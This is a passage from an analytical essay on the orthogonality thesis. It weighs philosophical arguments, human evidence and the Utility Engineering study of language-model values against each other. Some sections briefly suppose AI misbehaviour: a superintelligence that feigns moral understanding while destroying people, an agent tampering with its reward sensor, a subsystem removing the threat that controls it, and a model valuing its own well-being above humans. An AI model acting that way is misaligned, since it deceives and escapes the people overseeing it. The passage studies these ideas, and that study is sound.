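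Even philosophers who accept internalism may not hold a version strong enough for the argument. Many hold only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Dung therefore considers the strongest version, that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. The usual counterexample is the amoralist, such as a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics but feels no motivation to behave well. Strong internalists don't deny that such a professor could exist, but they say the professor is using moral words without making real moral judgments.

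A superintelligence could be in the same position. It might say that killing is wrong, explain why better than any philosopher, and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies only that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting". Being good at answering moral questions is an ability, and having an ability doesn't give an agent a reason to use it in any particular way.

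The reply works well against internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, but it doesn't refute Kant, whose claim was not only about how to use a word. Arbital distinguishes two views. The first is the ordinary view that people who call something right are claiming, among other things, that it motivates them. The second is that what is right must motivate any mind that understands it. Müller and Cannon's account of superintelligence depends on something like the second view. Dung's amoralist shows that the first view doesn't imply the second, but a Kantian can still insist that full understanding would move anyone and that the professor lacks it.

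Bostrom has an answer to this that doesn't depend on Hume. Even if beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh them. Arbital adds that it may not matter whether the machine "truly" understands right and wrong. If it predicts everything people will say about them, and never makes a worse plan for lack of understanding, that lack doesn't reduce its power.

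The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, sees cognitive deficits in psychopaths as a sign that people learn to respond to moral considerations together with other relevant facts. If so, building a superintelligence without moral abilities might be difficult. But a psychopath who reasons well would be a real example of someone who understands morality and isn't moved by it. Dung's distinction also applies, because Railton's evidence concerns moral abilities, and an agent could have those abilities without caring about using them for good.

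An agent that dropped a bad goal also wouldn't necessarily adopt a good one. Häggström, following a suggestion by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, imagines an agent's goals moving through a space of possible goals as it revises them. They could settle almost anywhere according to the orthogonality thesis, but only at the true morality if the Tall Order is true. An intermediate possibility is that a limited number of goals might be stable, and developers would have to start an AI close to a good one. The shield reading could therefore be right about how people lose goals and still give no reason to expect a superintelligence to become kind.

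### Competition between goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay from 2026, also predicts that narrow goals won't last, but for reasons unrelated to morality. It accepts that strange minds are possible and that great intelligence doesn't bring human values with it, but denies that an AI that keeps improving itself would keep a goal like making paperclips. It argues that where many agents compete, the winners will tend to be those whose goals directly favor becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open.

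The essay's main reason is that keeping a narrow goal would burden an AI. "Paperclip" is a rough human category for pieces of bent wire. An AI that came to understand the world in a completely different way would have to keep translating the category into its new terms. It would also have to resist improvements that might disturb the goal, while defending itself against rivals without this burden.

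The usual reply is that a paperclip maximizer would pursue science and resources just as eagerly as its rivals, because both lead to more paperclips. The essay accepts this but doubts that the two kinds of agent would do equally well in the long run. The difference might be small, and a small difference matters only in a long competition. A commenter on the Arbital article considers two projects whose productivity varies by chance, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap still has about a 48% chance of beating its rival. Over 100 independent periods, chance would average out enough to lower that to about 30%, and over 1,000 periods to about 5%.

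An AI that won early might therefore escape competitive pressure. The essay considers this objection but argues that keeping power forever would itself be a very hard problem that rewarded more intelligence. But an AI with no rivals left could become more intelligent in order to make paperclips. A reader of the essay also objects that ants do extremely well without being clever, so competition might favor huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents.

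A larger difficulty is that selection can make a goal less common without leading any agent to reconsider it. If a paperclip maximizer loses to a rival, paperclip maximizers become rarer, but the loser may still want paperclips until the end. This part of the argument therefore doesn't help decide between the tool and the shield.

The essay's remarks about people are more relevant. It notes that people still like sugar and sex, as their ancestors did, but that they also built the Large Hadron Collider, and some ruin their lives over chess. The essay suggests that a simple drive to gain status or see the next valley developed into much broader interests once combined with human intelligence. On this view, people's goals grew as they understood more, which fits neither reading very well.

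This is plausible, but a physicist may also be seeking status in a new way. The examples don't show whether the drive changed or only the means of satisfying it. People also still crave sugar, despite what they have learned from nutrition science.

### A defect in self-reflection

Arbital describes what the shield reading would mean for an AI. According to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, wanting something strange adds no difficulty beyond that of getting it. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to do at least as well.

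A superintelligence that makes paperclips because aliens pay it to can admit that paperclips are pointless, because it only wants the money. One that wants the paperclips themselves might give up if it noticed the same thing. To keep going, it might need a blind spot, or what Arbital calls "defects of reflectivity". If it did, the strong form would be false. An agent that couldn't think clearly about itself might also be worse at other things, in which case paid paperclip makers could become more intelligent than sincere ones. Like the believer, the sincere ones would keep their goal only as long as they avoided certain thoughts.

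Whether an agent would need this protection depends on what "pointless" means. People who call a goal pointless often mean that it does nothing for their other goals, and a paperclip maximizer has no others. If they mean that nothing could justify the goal, Arbital's answer is that a paperclip maximizer doesn't consider justification. When it considers rewriting part of its program, it considers how many paperclips would result, which is a factual question it can answer correctly without any blind spot. The maximizer might even know that it wants paperclips because of an accident in training, just as people know why they like sugar.

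This argument does not protect false beliefs in the same way, because an honest reasoner has a standing reason to revise its beliefs but not its final goals. Someone who thinks the sky is green won't want to start thinking it is blue, since that would mean believing something they consider false. But according to Arbital, an agent that understands its sensors will still want to look at the sky and believe what it sees. A paperclip maximizer has no similar test for its goal, because it wouldn't expect a test that told it when to stop wanting paperclips to lead to more of them.

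Researchers have also written mathematical descriptions of agents that can examine and modify themselves while keeping their goals, whatever those goals are. This is good evidence that reflection doesn't destroy goals in every possible mind. But according to Arbital, as of early 2017 the best of these designs needed too much computing power for anyone to build. One commenter objects that Gandhi's refusal shows only that an agent would try to keep its goals, not that it could become arbitrarily powerful while doing so.

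According to Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that only some goals would stay stable in powerful systems that reflect on themselves, though he doesn't think this is the most likely possibility. The stable goals might be about the system's own sensory input, because developers could supervise those most easily, and might not include goals that are good for people.

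### Telling the two readings apart

To find out whether an excuse only helps someone pursue a goal or protects the goal from being given up, one would have to take the excuse away and see what happened to the goal. Suppose a man works eighty hours a week and says his family needs the money. Someone then shows him that they have plenty and would much rather have him at home. If he admits this and keeps working just as hard because he still wants to, the excuse only helped him pursue the goal. If he loses interest in the work, the excuse may have been protecting it.

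There are at least two ways to misread the result. He might switch to another excuse, such as his colleagues' dependence on him, in which case the result wouldn't show what he does without one. Or his final goal might always have been his family's welfare, and he worked long hours because he mistakenly thought it helped them. In that case, cutting his hours would show only that he had corrected an instrumental goal.

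A good experiment would first establish what people wanted for its own sake, perhaps by asking whether they would still want it if it did nothing for their other aims. The experimenters would then challenge the excuses of a randomly chosen half and check that they hadn't found new ones. Months later, they would measure what both halves said they wanted and what they did when they thought nobody was watching. They would also need to avoid shaming anyone, because embarrassed people might drop a goal without examining it.

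The experiments on tables, interviews and debates mostly measured what people believed, so they didn't test this. Drobner's study comes somewhat closer, because people who couldn't dispute a bad IQ result changed how much they said the test mattered. This change in what they claimed to care about apparently served their wish to think well of themselves, which survived the bad news. The result somewhat favors the tool reading, but nobody tested what people would do if they couldn't reassess the test's importance either.

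*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* says its argument would be weaker if reflection didn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or in AI systems. That is the right kind of test, but the paper supports its view of people with examples such as rockets and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, and cites no experiments on people who examined their goals.

Everyday observation suggests the answer depends on the kind of goal. Hunger and the taste for sugar persist however well people understand them, so they don't need rationalization to protect them. Commitments to careers, causes and faiths seem more fragile, and people sometimes abandon them after thinking hard. But these commitments also depend much more on beliefs about the world, so it is harder to tell whether someone has given up a final goal or only a plan for achieving it. If someone persuaded a random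 half of a group of believers to read the book they had been avoiding, some of them might lose their faith. Finding out whether they had also lost a goal would require checking whether they still cared about whatever had drawn them to the faith.

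## What can evidence from one species show about the orthogonality thesis?

Suppose someone ran that experiment and found that the cleverest believers held on to their goals as firmly as everyone else. Whether this would support the orthogonality thesis depends on which version is meant, because people use the name for at least three different claims. The possibility version is that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. The no-contrivance version is that such an agent wouldn't need anything peculiar in its design, like a blind spot about its own goals. The statistical version is that intelligence and goals are unrelated in the minds people are likely to build, so we couldn't infer anything about what an AI wanted from how intelligent it was.

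### What a human example could prove

Bostrom defends the possibility version of the thesis. One example can prove that something is possible, so human examples can support it. The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked for years on Fermat's Last Theorem, which shows that a highly intelligent agent can care a great deal about a centuries-old puzzle, but not that a far more intelligent agent could.

One example can also refute a universal claim. A single brilliant physicist with a sweet tooth disproves the claim that general intelligence always frees an agent from its evolved drives. But the example does so only for human levels of intelligence. A mind far more intelligent than ours might still be free of such drives. Müller and Cannon's argument was about a mind of that kind, so the example doesn't refute it.

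Arbital's strong form of the thesis says that combining intelligence with a particular goal takes no special contrivance. Humans give this some support, because they can do physics and still love sugar without anyone having designed them that way. But if people need rationalization to protect their goals, they are evidence against the strong form instead. That evidence couldn't refute it, since another kind of mind might keep the same goals without rationalizing.

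Researchers could test whether such a shield impairs thinking by comparing people who want something for its own sake with people who pursue it for money. If amateur birdwatchers planned their trips worse than equally experienced ecologists who counted birds for a salary, that would be weak evidence that an unusual final goal interferes with thinking. If the amateurs planned just as well, any impairment would have to be too small to notice.

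Even a small loss of efficiency might matter. In the comments on the Arbital article, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed that, for the thesis to hold, the gap would have to shrink toward nothing as systems became more sophisticated. He thinks 99% confidence in the thesis is far too high even if the maximizer has to be only half as efficient, though he would then call the thesis at least "very likely". Studies of birdwatchers can't settle whether wanting paperclips would make a mind far beyond the human range 5% less efficient.

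A single example can't establish the statistical version of the thesis, which is about how often goals and intelligence go together. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that people often shift from the possibility version to this one, partly because "orthogonal" suggests "uncorrelated". When its author polled readers on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. Both polls were tiny, and the wording affected the answers.

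According to the post, showing that a combination of intelligence and goals is possible has almost no bearing on how likely it is. One commenter borrows an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel: people could in principle give cars any goals, but this has little to do with the goals cars will have. The post also lists two ways the statistical version of the thesis could fail, but gives no estimate of how likely they are. Most developers want AI that people can live with, and this alone could make high intelligence and human-friendly goals go together in practice. An AI might also be unable to model social behavior well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility.

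In another comment, Byrnes accepts something like the statistical version for the space of all possible intelligent algorithms, but he doesn't expect programmers to pick from that space at random. Anyone who claims that intelligence and goals are unrelated therefore has to say which population they mean. People aren't a sample of all possible minds or of the minds that developers will build.

Human evidence for the statistical version would also have to be a pattern across many people. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* begins with a list of scientists whose politics and morals had little in common. Robert Oppenheimer was left-wing and John von Neumann right-wing, Charles Darwin was humanitarian and Isaac Newton vindictive, and the mathematician Ted Kaczynski killed people with homemade bombs. Armstrong says only that such examples hint that intelligence has little effect on ethics,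 and even that hint is rather weak, because a group can be varied and still differ from everyone else on average. If 20% of the public were vindictive but only 5% of scientists, being a scientist and being vindictive would be clearly related, yet it would still be easy to list many vindictive scientists.

### Close relatives with different goals

Bostrom imagines a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form "a small and fairly tight cluster". The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had brains with the same parts, the same layers of cortex and the same types of neuron. According to Bostrom, their personalities may seem completely different to us because we judge distances between minds by the differences we are used to seeing among people.

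If highly intelligent people defend their drives as much as others do, the cause could be something about the brain that all humans share. A non-human mind might have nothing like it, which is a reason not to generalize from people to AI.

A reader who replied to Müller and Cannon on an online forum used the same point to support the thesis. People are close relatives, so the differences between them can be only a tiny part of what is possible. Yet people have spent long periods pursuing goals as different as proving Fermat's theorem, reaching nirvana, winning the lottery at any cost and exterminating whole peoples. If such similar minds can have such different goals, the reader argued, minds in general should vary even more, and it would be odd if a highly intelligent AI could have only a few goals.

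People hardly differ in intelligence on the scale that matters here. Wiles and an average mathematics student would be close neighbors on it, just as Arendt and Hill are. This makes the variety of human goals stronger evidence for the possibility version of the thesis, but it also means that we can't learn much from humans about what happens to goals as intelligence grows.

The forum reply may also overstate how varied human goals are. Its standard for minds is Bostrom's full range of possible minds, but its standard for goals is everyday human variation. Compared with a mind whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on an island, the mathematician and the monk have a lot in common, since both presumably want food, sleep and someone's approval. Their more distinctive aims may be instrumental, if the monk meditates to stop suffering and the mathematician would have been happy with another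 famous problem.

Armstrong writes that people seem to vary much more in their instrumental goals than in their final ones. He still thinks the variety of final goals is large, citing saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and people in the past who enjoyed watching executions. But it is hard to say how much of this variety would remain if we traced each person's aims back to what they want for its own sake.

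### How a narrow range hides a trend

A narrow range of ability also makes a trend harder to detect, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Suppose more intelligent agents give up inherited goals more readily, with a correlation of 0.5 across the full range of minds. Researchers who tested only people would find a much weaker correlation.

To calculate a correlation between ability and goals, researchers would first need a number for each agent's goals. Goals have no natural order, as *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out, so researchers have to choose something to measure, which could be how readily an agent gives up an inherited goal after thinking about it. Suppose they measure both ability and this score in standard deviations (the typical spread across the full range of minds). A correlation of 0.5 then means that the score rises on average by 0.5 standard deviations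 for each standard deviation of ability. Differences in ability account for 0.5², or 0.25, of the variance in the score, and everything else accounts for the other 0.75.

Now suppose that the spread of ability among people is only 30% as large, while everything else stays the same. Ability adds (0.5 × 0.3)², or 0.0225, to the variance, and the other causes still add 0.75, for a total of 0.7725. The correlation among people is:

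(0.5 × 0.3) / √0.7725 ≈ 0.17

Ability accounts for a quarter of the variance across the full range (a correlation of 0.5), but for only about 3% among people (a correlation of 0.17). A study needs about 30 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger correlation at the usual significance level, and about 270 to have the same chance of detecting the smaller one.

Bostrom's cluster may be much tighter than this. If the spread among people were 3% of the full spread, the correlation would fall below 0.02, and a study would need about 26,000 people for the same chance of detecting it. A weak or absent trend among people, such as the roughly level bias in most of the numeracy studies, is therefore compatible with a strong trend across minds in general.

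However, a weak human trend isn't evidence of a strong overall one. The calculation starts by assuming a correlation of 0.5. To work backward from 0.17, researchers would have to know how narrow the human range is, which nobody does. If that range weren't narrow at all, the overall correlation would be 0.17 too.

The calculation also assumes the trend is a straight line. Someone who warms water from 20°C to 40°C will see no sign that it boils at 100°C. If goals began to converge only beyond the human range of intelligence, the correlation among people could be exactly zero, and testing more people wouldn't reveal the convergence.

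A strong tendency for more able people to abandon inherited goals would also be hard to interpret, because education might explain it. Education can improve people's scores on tests of reasoning, and spending longer at school among people with different values can lead them to question what their parents taught them. An AI could become highly intelligent without going through anything similar.

### Three hypotheses and one observation

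Invented numbers can illustrate how much evidence from humans could change a reasonable person's mind about three hypotheses. Under the free-goals hypothesis, agents can keep almost any goal at every level of intelligence. Under the late-convergence hypothesis, they can do so to well beyond the human level, but their goals converge at some much higher level. Under the early-loosening hypothesis, reflection already weakens people's hold on their goals, and does so more in people who reason better.

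Suppose we give each hypothesis a probability of one-third, then learn that able people defend their goals as much as others do. We assume this result has a 0.8 chance if goals are free. It has the same chance under late convergence, which makes the same prediction about people, but only a 0.2 chance under early loosening. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each starting probability by the matching chance, then divide each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1. The last column repeats the calculation for a second, independent result of the same kind.

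| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of the result | After one result | After two results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free goals | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Late convergence | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Early loosening | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The evidence counts heavily against early loosening, which makes the free-goals hypothesis and late convergence more probable by the same amount. More results of this kind cannot raise either above 0.5, because the two hypotheses predict the same results within the human range.

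People who start with different opinions can draw different lessons from the same result. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.6 to late convergence, 0.2 to free goals and 0.2 to early loosening. If she then learns that able people cling to their goals, her probabilities should change to 0.71, 0.24 and 0.06 respectively. She should then be more confident in late convergence, which implies that a superintelligence wouldn't cling to its goals.

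If late convergence came on gradually, it might leave a faint trace among people. The result would then be slightly less likely under late convergence, with a probability of perhaps 0.75. Starting from equal probabilities again, free goals would end up at 0.46 and late convergence at 0.43. This difference is small, and it depends on a number that nobody has a good way to estimate.

The actual evidence is also weaker than the imagined result. The experiments on numeracy tested how people defend their beliefs rather than their goals, so the findings are only a little less likely under early loosening than under the other hypotheses. If their probability were 0.5 under early loosening and 0.6 under each of the other two, the probability of early loosening would fall only from 0.33 to 0.29.

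### One evolutionary history

The last column of the table assumes that the second result is independent of the first. Two studies of different people can be independent as evidence about humans, but they are much less independent as evidence about minds in general, because all people inherited their brains from the same ancestors. If people defend their goals because of some inherited form of pride, a thousand studies of people will find the same behavior, and every other kind of mind may still lack it.

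A standard formula for clustered samples shows how quickly extra people stop helping. Suppose that half of the variation among minds in how firmly they hold their goals comes from differences between lineages, and half from differences within a lineage. Here a lineage is a group of minds with a common origin, such as humans or a family of AI systems. An average over n people is then as informative about minds in general as an average over this many minds from separate lineages:

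1 / (0.5 + 0.5/n)

If differences between lineages account for half of the variation among minds, a sample of 1,000 people provides about as much evidence about minds in general as two minds from separate lineages. Sampling all eight billion people would not raise that number. If lineages accounted for only a tenth of the variation, the limit would be 10. These proportions are guesses, but if lineages differ substantially, one species can provide only limited evidence about minds in general, however many of its members are studied.

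Shared ancestry is a problem for critics of the thesis too. Heylighen objects that classical decision theory assumes an agent's knowledge is independent of its values, although the two are connected in evolved organisms. But every organism has evolved, so organisms alone can't show whether the connection comes from intelligence or from evolution.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* draws two opposite lessons from the common origin of everything we normally call intelligence. Intelligence with a different origin might have quite different properties, in which case people would be a poor guide to it. Or perhaps only evolution, or a close imitation of it, can produce general intelligence. Developers would then have to imitate evolution or copy brains, and people would be a fairly good guide to the result.

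Language models are the nearest thing to a second lineage, although they learned from human writing. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. They found that models with higher scores on a broad test of knowledge had more similar values.

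If the estimates are right, intelligence and values are related among these models, contrary to the statistical version. *Utility Engineering* suggests that the likely cause is overlap in the models' training text. In that case, the models aren't independent cases either, and an equally capable model trained on different text might value different things. The models may have developed similar values without any of them reflecting on its goals.

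The less capable models also gave less consistent answers, and were more likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers make two models look different even if they value the same things, so part of the apparent convergence may be due only to the stronger models making fewer random choices.

The shared values also did not look like moral truths the models had discovered. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. It is unclear whether such preferences are goals, because in open-ended questions even the largest models chose the outcome they had rated highest only a little over 60% of the time.

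### Arguments that don't start from people

Evidence from humans can't show whether goals remain independent of intelligence at every level or converge somewhere above ours, but an argument about how intelligence works might. The most general such argument is that the space of possible minds is enormous. Arbital imagines minds that take a million bits to describe. There are 2^1,000,000 of them, so the claim that at least one wants paperclips has that many chances to be true.

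To someone who doubts the orthogonality thesis, the size of the space of possible minds supports only an "ultraweak" version, on which some possible mind wants paperclips but may not be very good at getting them. Arbital acknowledges that the argument from size applies equally well to minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Such minds may be possible, but they might be weak reasoners or hard to build.

Armstrong allows for exceptions much like Bostrom's, then makes a more specific argument using AIXI, an idealized agent described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable account of its surroundings that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. In a precise mathematical sense, no other agent does more than slightly better at getting reward. Hutter's description works for any reward signal, so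 AIXI's intelligence stays the same whatever the reward is for.

In an online draft, *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong wrote that the orthogonality thesis seems "trivially true" in the extreme theoretical case. The published paper drops the word "trivially". It also says its arguments make the thesis more likely for agents people could build, but don't prove it.

The published wording is safer, because AIXI has serious limits as an example. No computer can complete the calculations it requires, and the versions that a computer could run in principle need absurd amounts of computing power. AIXI also maximizes only the reward signal it receives. According to Arbital, the design would be hard to adapt to the goal of creating huge diamonds. If AIXI received reward whenever a sensor detected a diamond, a sensor tampered with to report diamonds would produce the same reward. So AIXI shows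 that an ideal reasoner could pursue any reward, but not that it could pursue any goal.

AIXI does not evaluate whether its reward is worth having, so it is not a counterexample to Müller and Cannon's claim about agents that can reflect on their goals. The self-examining agents that Arbital describes are more relevant to that claim, though, like AIXI, they are impractical.

Armstrong uses a thought experiment to try to extend the thesis from AIXI to real-world agents. He supposes that an agent with AIXI's unlimited resources and some goal G has to design an AI that could exist in our universe and would pursue G. If it succeeds, a highly intelligent real-world agent with goal G is possible. Armstrong says that anyone who denies that such an agent is possible has to believe that the unlimited agent would fail, and that a human society with a strong motive, huge resources and a million years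 to work on the task would fail too.

That does sound hard to believe, but the thought experiment mostly restates the disagreement. If no real machine could combine high intelligence with goal G, the best machine the super-agent could design for G would be less intelligent. Someone could also hold that a superintelligence with goal G is possible but unstable, because any small change in its values would move it further from G. The super-agent could then build the machine successfully, only for it to have lost goal G a century later.

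Armstrong's argument about human-level AI also relies on evidence about people. He assumes that if developers can build AI at all, they can build one with any goal a human has ever had. They could then push those goals further, for example by rewarding a saintly AI for ever more saintly behavior. He also observes that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything, and that the gun doesn't change their intelligence. A programmer could put both the threatener and the threatened person's roles into one system, with a simple part that checks progress toward a goal G and a clever part that fears punishment. The whole system would pursue G, although the clever part would want only to avoid punishment.

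This argument uses human evidence better than counting vindictive scientists does, because it requires only that a capable mind can be directed toward an arbitrary task. But it works best at the human level, because if the clever part of a mind far surpassed the part controlling it by threat, it might find a way to remove the threat.

Armstrong separates two ways the orthogonality thesis could fail for superintelligence. Convergence would mean that every superintelligence people design ends up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is the weaker claim that large categories of goals are out of reach. He thinks convergence is very unlikely because designers who knew about it would do everything they could to prevent it. A dictator who wanted an AI that ignored morality, for instance, would try to keep it from ever developing an interest in the subject. Armstrong admits that his arguments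 work less well against incompleteness.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong argues mostly against the strongest form of convergence. Goals could be strongly related to intelligence even if superintelligences didn't all share the same few goals. The post adds that someone might yet discover a law connecting goals and intelligence, since the law of gravity would have looked wildly improbable to anyone who guessed it long before its discovery. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to expect such a law.

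Perhaps Armstrong's best argument concerns oracles, by which he means superintelligent systems that accurately answer questions about the world. If people could build an oracle, they could connect it to an AI of ordinary human ability with goal G. The AI would ask the oracle what each of its possible actions would lead to and choose the one that best achieved G. Armstrong argues that the two together would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. Any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, and it would be strange if that ability worked only for agents with certain goals.

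The combined system might be less capable than Armstrong suggests, since an AI of human ability may not think of the best actions to ask about. If the oracle also proposed actions, it would be doing more than answering questions about the world, and a critic could again ask whether it would accept any goal it was given. Even so, someone who believes in late convergence has to explain why an oracle is impossible, or why a weaker AI couldn't use one for its own ends.

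One possible practical explanation is that developers can reach superintelligence only by copying human brains or simulating evolution, and that attempts to build an oracle first all fail. The minds people built would then start out with something like human goals, though this wouldn't refute Bostrom's claim about what is possible in principle. Bostrom expects that a digital copy of a human mind might inherit that person's motivations and keep some of them even after being enhanced to superintelligence. He urges caution about this prediction because the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt the goals. For example, a copying error might make a mathematician's copy lose interest in number theory without ever having considered whether the subject was worth studying.
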